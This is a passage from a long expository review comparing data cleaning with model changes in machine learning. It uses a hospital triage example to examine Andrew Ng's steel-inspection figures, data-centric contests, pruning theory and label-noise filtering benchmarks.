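The hospital therefore has good reason to correct its test labels, but it must then score every model on the corrected labels. Suppose the old model, trained on raw data, agrees with 86% of the raw test labels and 90% of the corrected ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels. A new model, trained on cleaned data, agrees with 91% of the corrected test labels. Cleaning the training data gained 1 point. The other 4 points of the apparent gain from 86% to 91% came from correcting the test labels.

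Deleting suspect test cases can raise measured accuracy without any change to the model. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 test patients. A detector flags 80 patients, including 60 the model gets wrong, and the hospital deletes them all from the test set. That leaves 40 errors among 920 patients, so accuracy rises from 90% to 95.7%. The example is realistic because detectors flag cases to whose labels a model assigns a low probability.

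Some of the 60 cases may be correctly labelled heart attacks with unremarkable symptoms. These cases no longer lower the score, but similar patients will keep arriving at the emergency department. Abstention creates the same problem, so researchers should compare abstaining models at equal coverage.

A safer procedure is to have doctors relabel the whole test set, or a random sample of it, without seeing any model's predictions. Rereading only the flagged test cases would miss the errors that the model shares with the labels. The hospital should keep the difficult cases in the test set and settle the labels before it scores any of the four models. Northcutt and colleagues recommend prioritizing the quality of test labels over that of training labels when money is short, but they leave open how best to divide a budget between the two.

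### Andrew Ng's steel-inspection figures

The best-known comparison of improving the data with changing the model comes from a talk Andrew Ng gave online on 24 March 2021. In his example, a steel plant wanted to detect 39 types of defect in images of steel sheets. HackerNoon's *Perks of Having Data-Centric AI in the Corporate World* gives the baseline accuracy as 76.2% and the target as 90%. According to 1Cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021), changing the model gained nothing and improving the data gained 16.9 points, which would bring accuracy to 93.1%. Both sources are second-hand accounts of figures Ng presented.

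Ng described the work in a later talk, *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021). A few teams spent months tuning the model and trying other network architectures without any improvement. One of his engineers, using his company's tools, then raised accuracy above 90% in about two weeks.

He also cited two other projects, on solar-panel defects and surface inspection. In the later talk he said that data work improved the solar-panel results much more than model work did, but he gave no figures for either project. *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* (2023), which recounts the March talk, says that data work helped more than model work in both projects, but it also gives no figures.

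Ng had a commercial interest in the result. He was the founder and chief executive of Landing AI, which Kahn (2022), in *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get 'data-centric'*, describes as building software that helps people without coding skills make and maintain AI systems. The company has published an account of a steel project, *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code*, as sales material. This is almost certainly the project in Ng's talk, because both accounts have the same 39 types of defect and the same example of inconsistent labelling.

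Ng reported three of the four results in a two-by-two design, leaving out the combination of better data and a tuned model. The model probably didn't stay fixed during the data work, because Landing AI describes the result as "a new deep-learning model" and says that the team spent some of its time, though less than 10%, on model iterations. Landing AI gives the new model's accuracy as 93% "at detecting critical defects". If the 76.2% baseline covered all defects, the difference between the two figures doesn't measure an improvement.

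The data work took two weeks and the model work took months, which makes the data result more impressive. But the starting points were also unequal. According to Landing AI, the plant had been developing its inspection model for years. Further tuning may have had little left to improve, while the labels had problems that nobody had noticed. In a factory with careful labels and an untuned model, changing the model could help more than cleaning the data.

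Ng's example of a labelling problem is too small to explain the 16.9-point gain. Two labellers drew boxes differently around specks of lubricant on the steel, and his engineer got them to agree on one method. But only about 30 of roughly 10,000 images showed this defect. If the test images had the same mix, fixing its labels could directly affect about 0.3% of them. Even if the plant averaged accuracy over the 39 types of defect, one type would account for at most 2.6 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps similar corrections to the labels of other defects.

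None of these accounts reports the size of the test set, the number of training runs, or whether the team also relabelled the test images. The last omission matters most, because inconsistent test labels might explain why months of model work achieved nothing. If two labellers had followed different conventions in the test set, no model could have agreed with both, and relabelling the test images consistently would have raised the score of any reasonable model, including the old one.

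Ng's general claims are more modest than the steel figures. In his letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, published on the day of the March talk, he wrote that data work brings faster progress in many applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples. In another talk, *From Big Data to Good Data with Andrew Ng* (2021), he said that tuning matters, but that after reasonable tuning, time spent on data often brings at least as much progress as the same time spent on the model. The steel project is consistent with this, but *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* argues that isolated success stories cannot prove that one approach is superior.

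The steel project also provides little evidence about filtering. Ng advises developers with small datasets to throw out bad examples, such as out-of-focus photographs, but the only data work he describes at the steel plant is making labels consistent.

### Contests with a fixed model

Ng's 2021 contest with handwritten Roman numerals, the Data-Centric AI Competition, is better documented. Entrants started with 2,880 images and could submit at most 10,000 per entry. The organisers trained the same network, a cut-down ResNet50, on every entry and measured its accuracy on a hidden test set of 2,420 images. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants made 2,500 submissions and raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for humans.

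In *A Data-Centric Approach for Training Deep Neural Networks with Less Data* (Motamedi, Sakharnykh and Kaldewey, 2021), a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA described one of the winning entries and measured test accuracy after each stage.

| Data | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,067 | 64% |
| Cleaned | 1,370 | 69% |
| Cleaned, plus newly gathered images | 8,229 | 83% |
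| Cleaned, plus newly gathered and synthetic images | 9,455 | 84% |

Cleaning accounts for 5 of the 20 points and new images for 14. The last point came from synthetic images, which amounts to about 24 test images and could be due to chance. In the cleaning stage, Motamedi and colleagues removed duplicates, corrected labels, deleted invalid images, and set aside further images so that every numeral had the same number of images. Nobody can say how much each operation contributed without a run that deleted as many images at random.

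The other entries were similar in this respect. Mazumder and colleagues had expected entrants to concentrate on finding and fixing wrong labels, but automated methods of selecting and augmenting images did best. So even this contest, which Ng designed to promote data work, is weak evidence for cleaning in particular.

Another team's test also changed between measurements. In *Increasing Data Diversity with Iterative Sampling to Improve Performance*, Cavusoglu, Eryuksel and Altinuc (2021) deleted ambiguous images and corrected wrong labels, and accuracy on their validation set (the images they used to check progress) rose from 67.5% to 72.3%. They rightly did not count this as a gain, because they had also cleaned the validation set and added images to it. They left unchanged a set of about 52 sample numerals that the organisers had provided. Accuracy on those rose from 59.6% to 61.5%, a difference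 of one image, which is far too few to show whether the cleaning helped.

The contest could not show that improving the data helps more than changing the model, because its rules fixed the model. It produced results for a default model with raw and improved data, which fill one column of the two-by-two table. A different network might have scored 86% on the original images, or no better than 64%. There was probably some room for improvement, since the network scored 95% on its training images but only 64% on the test images. More varied data can reduce such a gap, but so can model changes that discourage memorising. Conventional contests fix the dataset instead, so they produce results only for raw data.

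The competition led to DataPerf, a set of five benchmarks that Mazumder and colleagues, including Ng, built to compare methods of working with data. Two cover selecting training examples, one for speech and one for image recognition. The others cover finding wrong labels, buying data on a fixed budget, and finding prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. The speech benchmark limits entrants to 25 or 60 training examples, so nobody can win just by adding more data.

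The benchmark for finding wrong labels includes a random control. Entrants receive images, some with wrong labels, and submit an order for checking them. The server then corrects the labels in that order, retraining a classifier after each one. The score is the share of images checked before the classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have with every label corrected. Random order scored 51.75%, and DataScope, a method that estimates how much each example helps or harms accuracy, scored 15.54%.

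A detector that saves 70% of the checking would be useful to a hospital, although some conditions were favourable. Entrants had a separate validation set with correct labels, which a hospital would first have to create. Some errors were random flips, and the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. The result also compares one way of cleaning data with another, because the classifier was fixed, as in the earlier contest. A better classifier might have reached the same accuracy with less checking, or none.

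## What theory says about discarding training examples

Mathematical theory can isolate the effect of deleting examples, which the data contests do not. In a simple enough model of learning, researchers can calculate the test error for any rule about which examples to keep. Most of these calculations assume that one straight boundary separates the classes, and under that assumption deleting examples sometimes helps. A separate argument assumes a population of many small groups and gives a strong reason not to delete rare cases.

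### One straight boundary

Suppose each patient's record has N independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true rule multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The patient is critical if the total is positive and can wait if it is negative. Patients with totals near zero are borderline.

In symbols, a record is a vector x of N independent Gaussian numbers, and its true class is the sign of w\*·x, where w\* is the list of true weights, scaled to length 1. Three other sets of weights matter:

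- The labeller, who wrote the recorded labels, has weights w₁, and each recorded label is the sign of w₁·x.
- The pruner, which ranks the examples for deletion, has weights w₂, also of length 1. It ranks each example by |w₂·x|, the distance from its own boundary. Close examples count as hard and distant ones as easy.
- The learner fits its weights to the examples that remain.

The error of any of these depends only on the angle between its weights and the true ones. If ρ is the cosine of that angle,

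error = (1/π) arccos ρ

The two boundaries cross, and the labeller is wrong only about patients who fall between them. With ρ = 0.95, the angle between the boundaries is 18.2 degrees, so about one label in ten is wrong (18.2/180 = 10.1%).

"Hard" has a narrower meaning in this theory than in instance hardness. A hard example here is a borderline patient, whose chance of being critical is about 50%. If the pruner gave a heart attack patient a 1% chance of being critical, that patient would count as easy, because the patient is far from the pruner's boundary, even though on the wrong side of it.

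### Easy examples when data are scarce, hard ones when they are plentiful

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) used this setting to work out which examples to keep when all the labels are right. It compared training a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on the hardest examples, on the easiest examples and on a random selection of the same size.

When there were few examples per feature, keeping the easiest examples worked best and keeping the hardest did worse than random selection, but when there were many, keeping the hardest worked best. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples give a coarse outline of the rule and hard ones supply the detail. A learner with little data overfits the detail before it has the outline, whereas one with plenty of data learns the outline anyway. They found the same reversal when they trained a neural network on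 small photographs.

Their main result is that a perceptron's error can fall exponentially or faster with the number of examples kept, if developers prune more severely as their collection grows. With random selection, the error falls in proportion to one over the number of training examples. Pruning saves computing, but training a triage model on a few thousand records takes little computing anyway, and the hospital has already paid for the labels it would discard. The hospital would therefore care much more about whether the pruned set produces a better model than the full set.

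The exponential gain also requires an accurate pruner. If the pruner's boundary is 10 degrees off, it misclassifies 5.6% of patients, and keeping less than 24% of the data eventually brings no benefit. At 20 degrees, it misclassifies 11.1%, and the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable once developers keep about 30% or less. When Sorscher and colleagues tried existing scores on ImageNet, only a few allowed them to delete even 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

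### When the labels are wrong

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) added a labeller who makes mistakes. Assuming abundant data, an almost perfect pruner and a fixed share of examples to keep, they showed that it is best to keep the hardest examples when the labels are accurate and the easiest when they are inaccurate.

The second result makes sense because the wrong labels are concentrated near the true boundary. With ρ = 0.95, a patient exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of a wrong label. The chance is 38% at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.1% at a distance of 1. Deleting borderline patients therefore removes most of the errors. This pattern fits nurses who misjudge close calls reasonably well, but not a clerk who ticks the wrong box for a sprained ankle, or the random flips that researchers often inject into benchmark datasets.

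This theorem ranks deletion rules that keep the same share of the data, so it doesn't show that any of them beats keeping everything. Dohmatob and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 or 5,000 examples and accurate or inaccurate labels. They compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random selection, for shares ranging from a small fraction to the whole set. Using the full data gave the lowest error in every combination except 5,000 examples with accurate labels, where pruning gave a lower error.

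That comparison leaves out the "keep easy" rule, which is the one to use for poor labels according to the theorem. The missing results can be calculated from the theory's formulas. The table is for ρ = 0.95, a learner with squared loss, and unlimited data.

| Training set | Error of the trained classifier |
|---|---|
| All examples, recorded labels | 10.1% |
| Easiest half, chosen by a perfect pruner | 0.7% |
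| Easiest half, chosen by a pruner with the labeller's boundary | 10.1% |
| All examples, corrected labels | 0% |

With unlimited data, the learner reproduces the labeller's decision boundary, including its mistakes, so collecting more records of the same kind does not correct them. A perfect pruner, which discards exactly the mislabelled examples, removes nearly all of that error. However, such a pruner could classify patients itself, so there would be no need to train a model.

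The third row is closer to a hospital's position. If developers train the pruner on the nurses' labels, it learns the nurses' boundary. Every recorded label then matches the pruner's prediction, and choosing the easy half does not correct the angle. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse a rule that deletes examples whose labels conflict with the pruner's prediction, which is closer to what a label-error detector does. In this case, that rule would delete nothing. The hospital needs information from another source, such as a later diagnosis. It can then correct the label and keep the record.

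Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on ImageNet, using one network both to label the images and to rank them by difficulty. Keeping the easy images worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, while keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. This pattern agrees with the theory, but the smaller collection meant both less data and worse labels, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

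### Average scores and the hardest questions

In the same paper, Dohmatob and colleagues apply the theory to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems from worked solutions. They collected other researchers' results for versions of one model, Qwen2.5 32B, on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The first group of rows in the table covers the whole 2024 contest, and the second covers only its hardest questions.

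| Questions | Training examples | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 16.5% |
| All | 1,000, selected from 59,000 | 56.7% |
| All | 59,000 | 53.3% |
| All | 114,000 | 50.2% |
| Hardest | None | 1.0% |
| Hardest | 1,000 | 28.4% |
| Hardest | 10,000 | 52.1% |
| Hardest | 114,000 | 47.9% |
| Hardest | 1 million | 64.9% |

Training on the small selected set gave the best average performance, while training on the largest set gave the best performance on the hardest questions. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute this to the original model already being a good labeller for most of the questions and a poor one for the hardest. They did not measure ρ for either group, so this is an interpretation after the fact.

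The evidence for the small set is also thin. A year's AIME has 30 questions, so the gap between 56.7% and 53.3% is one question. The datasets came from different projects and differ in quality as well as size, which may be why 10,000 examples did better than 114,000 on the hardest questions. The rise from 28.4% to 64.9% is harder to dismiss. If the same is true of triage, a hospital that chooses its training set by average accuracy could pick the one that does worse on its most difficult cases.

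### Keeping only 2N examples

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, found that when labels are accurate and patients far outnumber features, a learner with squared loss should keep only about 2N examples from near the decision boundary, where N is the number of features. Its error then falls in proportion to P⁻¹ instead of P⁻¹ᐟ², where P is the number of examples collected. With 40 features and 4,000 patients, the hospital would keep 80 records and delete 3,920. If it collected records from 100 times as many patients, its error would fall to a hundredth of the earlier level with the best 80 records, compared with a tenth if it used them all.

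The choice of loss explains much of this. Squared loss is the squared difference between the score and the label, which is +1 or −1. If a critical patient (label +1) gets a score of +3, the classifier is right, but the loss is (3 − 1)² = 4 because the score overshot the label. Obvious cases therefore shift the boundary away from where it should be. When all the remaining patients are about equally far from the boundary, no score has to overshoot.

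Other losses do not have this problem. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) calculated the error for squared loss and for a maximum-margin classifier in the same Gaussian setting, with all the data kept. A maximum-margin classifier places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The table applies their formulas and Dohmatob's to the hospital with 40 features and 4,000 accurately labelled patients.

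| Training data | Learner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 records | Squared loss | 2.4% |
| The 80 hardest | Squared loss | 0.27% |
| The best 80 | Squared loss | 0.23% |
| All 4,000 records | Maximum margin | 0.50% |

Dohmatob found that the ideal rule skips patients almost exactly on the boundary and keeps a thin band just beyond them, so the best 80 differ slightly from the hardest 80. This corrects the two earlier papers, which recommended keeping the very hardest.

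In the case most favourable to deletion, changing the learner reduces the error from 2.4% to 0.50% without deleting any records, which is almost nine-tenths of the improvement that the best deletion rule achieves. Logistic regression, which minimises log loss, can match the new learner if developers tune it properly. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin result as they weaken regularisation, the penalty on large weights.

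The remaining difference comes from the pruner. Aubin and colleagues calculated the lowest error that any method could achieve from the records and labels alone, which here is 0.44%. Training on the pruned set gives a lower error because Dohmatob assumes a pruner that already has access to the true boundary, which a real pruner would have to learn. The choice of records then passes some of that information to the learner.

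Dohmatob found that when features far outnumber patients, a perfect pruner should keep the easiest 54% of the records. With 100 patients and 10,000 genetic measurements on each, this lowers the error only from about 47.5% to 47.1%, while random guessing would give 50%. By Dohmatob's formula, it is best to keep every record once the pruner's angle exceeds 30 degrees, the point at which it misclassifies one patient in six. No hospital could train a pruner that accurate on these data, because a classifier trained on them has an error of about 47%.

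*Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) addresses this circularity directly in a related problem, where developers have a pool of unlabelled examples and can label only some of them. Earlier theorists had not counted the labels needed to train the pruner, but Cui and Lu counted them toward the same limit. When the pool had as many examples as features, choosing easy examples worked better than choosing hard ones if developers were given a perfect pruner, but consistently worse if they had to train their own. An inaccurate pruner selects examples that look easy according to its own mistaken boundary, and the learner can then repeat the mistake.

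Cui and Lu also ran the procedure on chest X-rays, some from patients with pneumonia. They labelled a random sample, trained a first classifier on it, and used the rest of the labelling budget on the images nearest its boundary. The final error was high when the first sample was very small, because the first classifier led to poor choices of images. It rose again when the first sample used most of the budget and left little for images near the boundary.

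### Rare cases and memorisation

If a single straight boundary classifies every patient, the same weights apply to all of them, so each patient's record provides evidence about every other patient. A learner can therefore lose 98% of the records and still find the rule. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) drops the assumption of a single boundary. It models a population made up of many subpopulations, a few common and many rare, in which a learner may be unable to classify a subpopulation until it has seen at least one member.

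In an archive of patient visits, some subpopulations will appear only once. Suppose the archive holds one heart attack patient whose only symptoms were nausea and fatigue, and nothing in the other records suggests that such a patient is critical. The model can then get this label right only by memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation by how much training on a record changes the model's prediction for that record.

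Whether it is useful for a classifier to memorise an unusual patient's label depends on how many similar patients arrive later. If the case was a one-off, there will be almost none. If such patients make up about one in n visits, where n is the number of training records, memorising this label should improve predictions for all the others. The hospital can't tell from a single record which is true. Memorising a one-off does little harm, while missing a real subpopulation does more, so the best learner memorises the label in both cases.

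Feldman puts a number on the cost. If α is the unknown frequency of a subpopulation, then its expected frequency after it has appeared exactly once is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over the possible frequencies. Each one-off example that the model fails to fit adds τ₁ to the expected error. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Multiplying the two gives 8%. A model that has to guess among ten classes will get some of these right, and Feldman estimates the extra error at about 7 percentage points, on top of a best possible error of about 15%.

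Deleting a record has the same effect as failing to fit it, unless the model can infer the label from the rest of the archive. The theory therefore predicts that removing hard cases will raise the error on rare kinds of patient, and that total error will rise more in archives with more one-off cases. The first paper's follow-up, by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, supports this. Among the memorised examples in standard image collections, they found wrong labels, outliers and correctly labelled atypical images. Removing these examples from the training set significantly lowered accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that removal may do further harm, because memorised rare examples may also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

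The mislabelled ankle patient belongs to a common group, so the model can infer the right label from the other ankle patients. Deleting that record loses almost nothing, and memorising its wrong label can do harm. For a one-off patient, Feldman shows that the model should memorise the recorded label if it is more likely to be right than any alternative, even though some such labels will be wrong. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a record's influence on its own prediction does not distinguish mislabelled examples from useful rare ones. Having a doctor reread the file can work better than either memorising or deleting the record.

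Feldman's result depends on two conditions. Enough subpopulations must have a frequency near 1/n, because otherwise τ₁ is negligible and memorising one-offs helps little. What the model learns from one member of a subpopulation must also carry over to the others. Nobody has shown that emergency patients follow Zipf's law, so the 7 points illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast for triage.

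### Assumptions that fail in a hospital

All these theorems measure average error, so a missed heart attack counts the same as a false alarm. In the Gaussian setting half of all patients are critical, compared with about 6% in the triage data that Brown and colleagues used. A classifier can also have a low average error while failing on every patient in a rare group. If the group makes up one visit in 100,000, these failures add at most 0.001 percentage points to the error rate, but the 5.3 million visits in the Northern California triage study would include about 53 of them. Pruning may also remove a larger share of the rarer class. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning with every score they tested on ImageNet made class imbalance worse, and they had to rebalance the classes to prevent a loss of accuracy.

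The main results also assume that future patients come from the same distribution as the archive. Even if the Gaussian theory allowed new kinds of patient, it would understate the danger of deleting records, because it assumes that one set of weights is correct for every patient, and a learner that finds those weights will classify new kinds of patient correctly too. In a real hospital, symptoms can relate to illness differently in patients who were rare in the archive, and the deleted records may have been the only ones that showed this. The theory cannot represent this damage because it has a single boundary, though experiments on subgroups can measure it.

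The assumption about the pruner is probably the least realistic. In the Gaussian setting, even a pruner that misclassifies 10% of patients is almost never wrong about the clear cases, misclassifying roughly one patient in 800 at a distance of 1 from its boundary. But real models make confident mistakes about correctly labelled patients, as Paiva and colleagues found in the COVID-19 records, so a hospital could not rely on a deletion rule without having doctors reread the files first.

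## Benchmark experiments on removing and correcting data

According to the theory, deleting examples can help when many labels are wrong and the filter has information that the labels lack. Benchmark experiments test this on real datasets, although in most of these experiments the researchers added the wrong labels themselves.

### The first classifier filters

Filtering with classifiers grew out of a mapping problem. Brodley and Friedl wanted to use satellite data to classify land as forest, grassland, tundra and so on, but the three existing maps of global land cover agreed on only about 20% of the land. Their filter, described in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), uses cross-validation to train three simple classifiers: a decision tree, a linear classifier, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. The majority version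 of the filter deletes an example if at least two of the three misclassify it, while the consensus version requires all three to do so.

They tested the filters on the land-cover data, credit applications, two sets of outdoor images, and daily records of bush fires in Australia. For each dataset, they worked out which classes people tend to confuse, mostly by asking experts, and swapped some training labels between those classes, leaving the test data unchanged.

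With 14% of the land-cover labels wrong, the majority filter raised the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 85.0%, close to the 87.3% it reached without added errors. With 3.5% of the labels wrong, the filter deleted 569 of about 3,060 training examples, of which only about 101 were added errors, but accuracy still rose by 3 points. Without added errors, filtering made no significant difference on the land-cover data, and on one of the image datasets it lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 94.6%.

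Brodley and Friedl also tried changing the model by letting the three classifiers vote on each test case. They tested both single classifiers and the vote, with and without filtering the training data. The table shows accuracy on the land-cover data when 14% of the labels were wrong and the consensus filter was used for filtering.

| | Nearest neighbour alone | Vote of three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
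| Unfiltered data | 76.5% | 80.1% |
| Filtered data | 82.8% | 85.4% |

Filtering raised accuracy by 5.8 points on average, and voting raised it by 3.1. The two did about equally well on one of the image datasets with 6% of the labels wrong, where voting raised accuracy from 90.9% to 95.2% and filtering raised it to 95.0%. Voting is not designed specifically to handle wrong labels, so a method that is might have done better.

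Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier later deleted hard instances before training and reported higher accuracy on most of their datasets. Such a gain is meaningful only if developers split the data before filtering, so that the hard instances stay in the test folds.

Keeping the hard cases in the test set is necessary, but accuracy alone is not a sufficient measure. In the fire data, the task was to grade each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire). With no errors added, the majority filter raised a decision tree's accuracy from 62.0% to 70.6%. It did this by deleting about 95% of the days with fires from the training set (923 of 972 on average), and it almost always deleted all 16 days in the two most severe grades. A safety team that judged the filter by accuracy would have adopted it, even though predicting "no fire" every day would have scored about 72%. Brodley and Friedl suspected that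 the features could not distinguish the grades or that the grading was too subjective.

### Real errors of five kinds

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) ran a much broader test on 14 datasets with real errors, such as census records and restaurant listings. They studied five types of error: missing values, outliers, duplicates, inconsistencies (such as "CA" and "California" in the same column) and wrong labels. They tried seven learning algorithms, including logistic regression, random forests and two kinds of boosting, and tuned each one on both the raw and the cleaned data.

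Li and colleagues repeated every comparison on 20 random divisions into training and test data, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant. Running 20 tests at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and the project involved thousands of tests. They therefore used a stricter procedure that keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%.

Each cell in the table gives the share of comparisons in which cleaning helped, made no significant difference, or hurt. In the middle column, the researchers picked the best of the seven algorithms using validation data. In the last column, they also picked the best cleaning method, where they had more than one.

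| Error type | Each algorithm | Best algorithm | Best algorithm and cleaning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49 / 27 / 24% | 57 / 21 / 21% | 33 / 50 / 17% |
| Wrong labels | 47 / 38 / 15% | 54 / 31 / 15% | Only one method |
| Outliers | 31 / 61 / 8% | 39 / 56 / 5% | 12 / 88 / 0% |
| Inconsistencies | 12 / 88 / 0% | 25 / 75 / 0% | Only one method |
| Duplicates | 11 / 67 / 22% | 12 / 56 / 31% | 12 / 50 / 38% |

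The last column is based on only six to eight comparisons per error type. For missing values, "cleaning" meant filling the gaps instead of deleting the incomplete records, and it did better than deletion about twice as often as it did worse. Removing duplicates sometimes did harm because the software also deleted records that only looked like duplicates.

Half of the comparisons behind the seemingly encouraging figures for wrong labels did not involve changing the training data. They compared the scores of a model already trained on cleaned data on raw and cleaned test labels. Cleaning the test labels raised the score in 68 of 91 cases. In the other half, cleaning the training labels helped in 17 of 91 cases, hurt in 20, and made no significant difference in 54. Even these results may overstate the benefit of cleaning the training labels, because the researchers scored the models trained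 on raw and cleaned labels on test labels that the same software had cleaned.

Most of the wrong labels were also artificial. Only the clothing dataset had real labeling errors, so Li and colleagues added errors to four others by flipping 5% of the labels, either in every class or in just one. On the clothing data, automatic cleaning hurt in 9 of 14 comparisons and helped in 3. Manual corrections worked better there than automatic cleaning.

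### Does searching for a better model make cleaning unnecessary?

Many developers now use software that tries a range of models and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The middle column of the table shows the results of a small search of this kind, over seven conventional algorithms. If a good search could replace cleaning, the benefit of cleaning should shrink once the best algorithm is in use. For missing values and outliers, cleaning helped slightly more often with the best algorithm. Cleaning training labels had little benefit to begin with, and with the best algorithm it helped in 3 of 13 cases and hurt in 4. A larger search might still find models that cope better with errors.

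The summary gives the number of significant differences but not their size, so it cannot show whether cleaning or model choice improved accuracy more. One worked example, on a dataset of brain recordings with outliers, does include the sizes. On a single split of the data, replacing the outliers raised logistic regression's accuracy from 63.4% to 66.8%. Choosing the best algorithm without cleaning raised it to 86.2%, and doing both raised it to 95.6%. Changing the model therefore helped far more than cleaning in this example, and it also increased the gain from cleaning from 3.4 to 9.4 percentage points. Logistic regression was a poor choice for these data, so a team that already had a good model could not expect a similar gain from changing it.

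### Filtering and noise-robust training

Li and colleagues also compared cleaning the data with training a neural network, which they treated as robust to errors, on the raw data. For wrong labels, cleaning did better in 11 of 13 comparisons and tied in the other two. But they used the best of seven algorithms for the cleaned data, and for the raw data they used one three-layer network with no special protection against wrong labels. Because both the model and the data differed, the result does not show which difference mattered.

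*Step-E* (Du, 2025) allows a fairer comparison because it used only one type of network. The network was trained on CIFAR-100N, a set of 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes, labeled by people. About 40% of these labels are wrong, and the correct ones are also available.

Step-E trains normally for ten epochs. After that, it ranks all the photographs by loss at the start of each epoch and skips those with the highest loss, gradually raising the skipped share to about 45%. This is noise-robust training, because the dataset stays intact and a photograph skipped in one epoch can return in the next, though Du calls it data cleaning. The closest competing method is a true filter, which deletes the 45% of photographs with the highest loss once, after the tenth epoch.

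| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the noisy labels | 43.3% |
| One-time filter | 43.9% |
| Step-E | 50.4% |
| Ordinary training on the correct labels | 60.5% |

Correcting every label would recover all the accuracy lost to wrong labels, while the filter recovered about 3% of it and Step-E about 41%. The filter selected photographs to remove after only ten epochs, whereas Step-E could keep updating its selection. By the end, about a third of the photographs Step-E skipped had correct labels, and Du warns that the method may drop rare patterns.

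Noise-robust training can also fail badly. When Du capped the loss at a fixed level chosen early in training, accuracy fell to 9.9%, probably because a photograph whose loss is above the cap no longer affects the model, and nearly half of the photographs were above it early in training.

Step-E's result has some weaknesses. Du designed the method and set its limit using the dataset's known error rate, which a hospital would have to estimate. The comparison also left out well-known noise-robust methods such as co-teaching, in which two networks choose training examples for each other. On an easier dataset with ten classes and about 9% of the labels wrong, Step-E raised accuracy from 83.9% to 85.3% in a single run. Training with correct labels gave 85.9%.

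### How the gain depends on the noise rate

Two studies from 2026 measured filtering at several noise rates but compared it only with ordinary training. In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) added label errors to two collections of overhead images and left the test labels correct. They tested confident learning, area under the margin, and a filter that keeps only the largest cluster of similar images in each class.

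The table shows their average gains alongside those of Brodley and Friedl for the nearest-neighbour classifier with the majority filter, and those of Du. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over ordinary training on the noisy labels.

| Data | Labels wrong | Gain from filtering | Gain from noise-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | None added | −0.1 | Not tested |
| Land cover | 3.5% | 3.1 | Not tested |
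| Land cover | 14% | 8.5 | Not tested |
| Land cover | 29% | 7.7 | Not tested |
| Images from above | 10% | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Images from above | 30% | 11.2 | Not tested |
| Images from above | 50% | 15.5 | Not tested |
| Images from above | 70% | 4.1 | Not tested |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | About 9% | Not tested | 1.4 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | About 40% | 0.6 | 7.1 |

Filtering improved accuracy only a little when few labels were wrong, more at intermediate error rates, and less again when most labels were wrong. The gain grows at first partly because more errors leave more accuracy to recover. In Kröber and colleagues' study, 10% noise lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and filtering recovered 2.6 of them.

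*An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter on three image collections with randomly flipped labels. The filter compares each image's label with those of similar images and measures how far the image lies from the centre of its cluster. Like Pickler and colleagues' best detector, it produced more false alarms when fewer labels were wrong. When 5% of the labels were wrong in a collection of about 130,000 photographs, the filter caught 99% of the roughly 6,500 errors but also deleted about 25,000 correctly labelled photographs. When 40% were wrong, 96% of the photographs it deleted were mislabelled.

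Fang and colleagues then retrained their networks on the remaining images. Accuracy improved most at 40% noise and fell in several low-noise settings. They describe deleting ambiguous images along with the mislabelled ones as a favourable trade-off, but the low-noise losses suggest this holds only when many labels are wrong.

### A negative result on 870,514 apps

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, by Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), used a far larger dataset than any of these experiments to predict which apps Google would remove for breaking its rules. The labels only recorded whether an app was still in the store at a later check, so an app that its developer had voluntarily withdrawn was labelled "removed", and a spam app that Google had not yet caught was labelled "stable".

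The researchers used three detectors to flag apps in a training set of 609,359. The first flagged apps with unusual features, the second flagged apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the other label, and the third flagged apps whose label differed from a logistic regression's prediction. The researchers deleted the flagged apps, retrained their model, and tested it on an unfiltered test set.

| Apps deleted | Number | AUC | Precision | Recall |
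|---|---|---|---|---|
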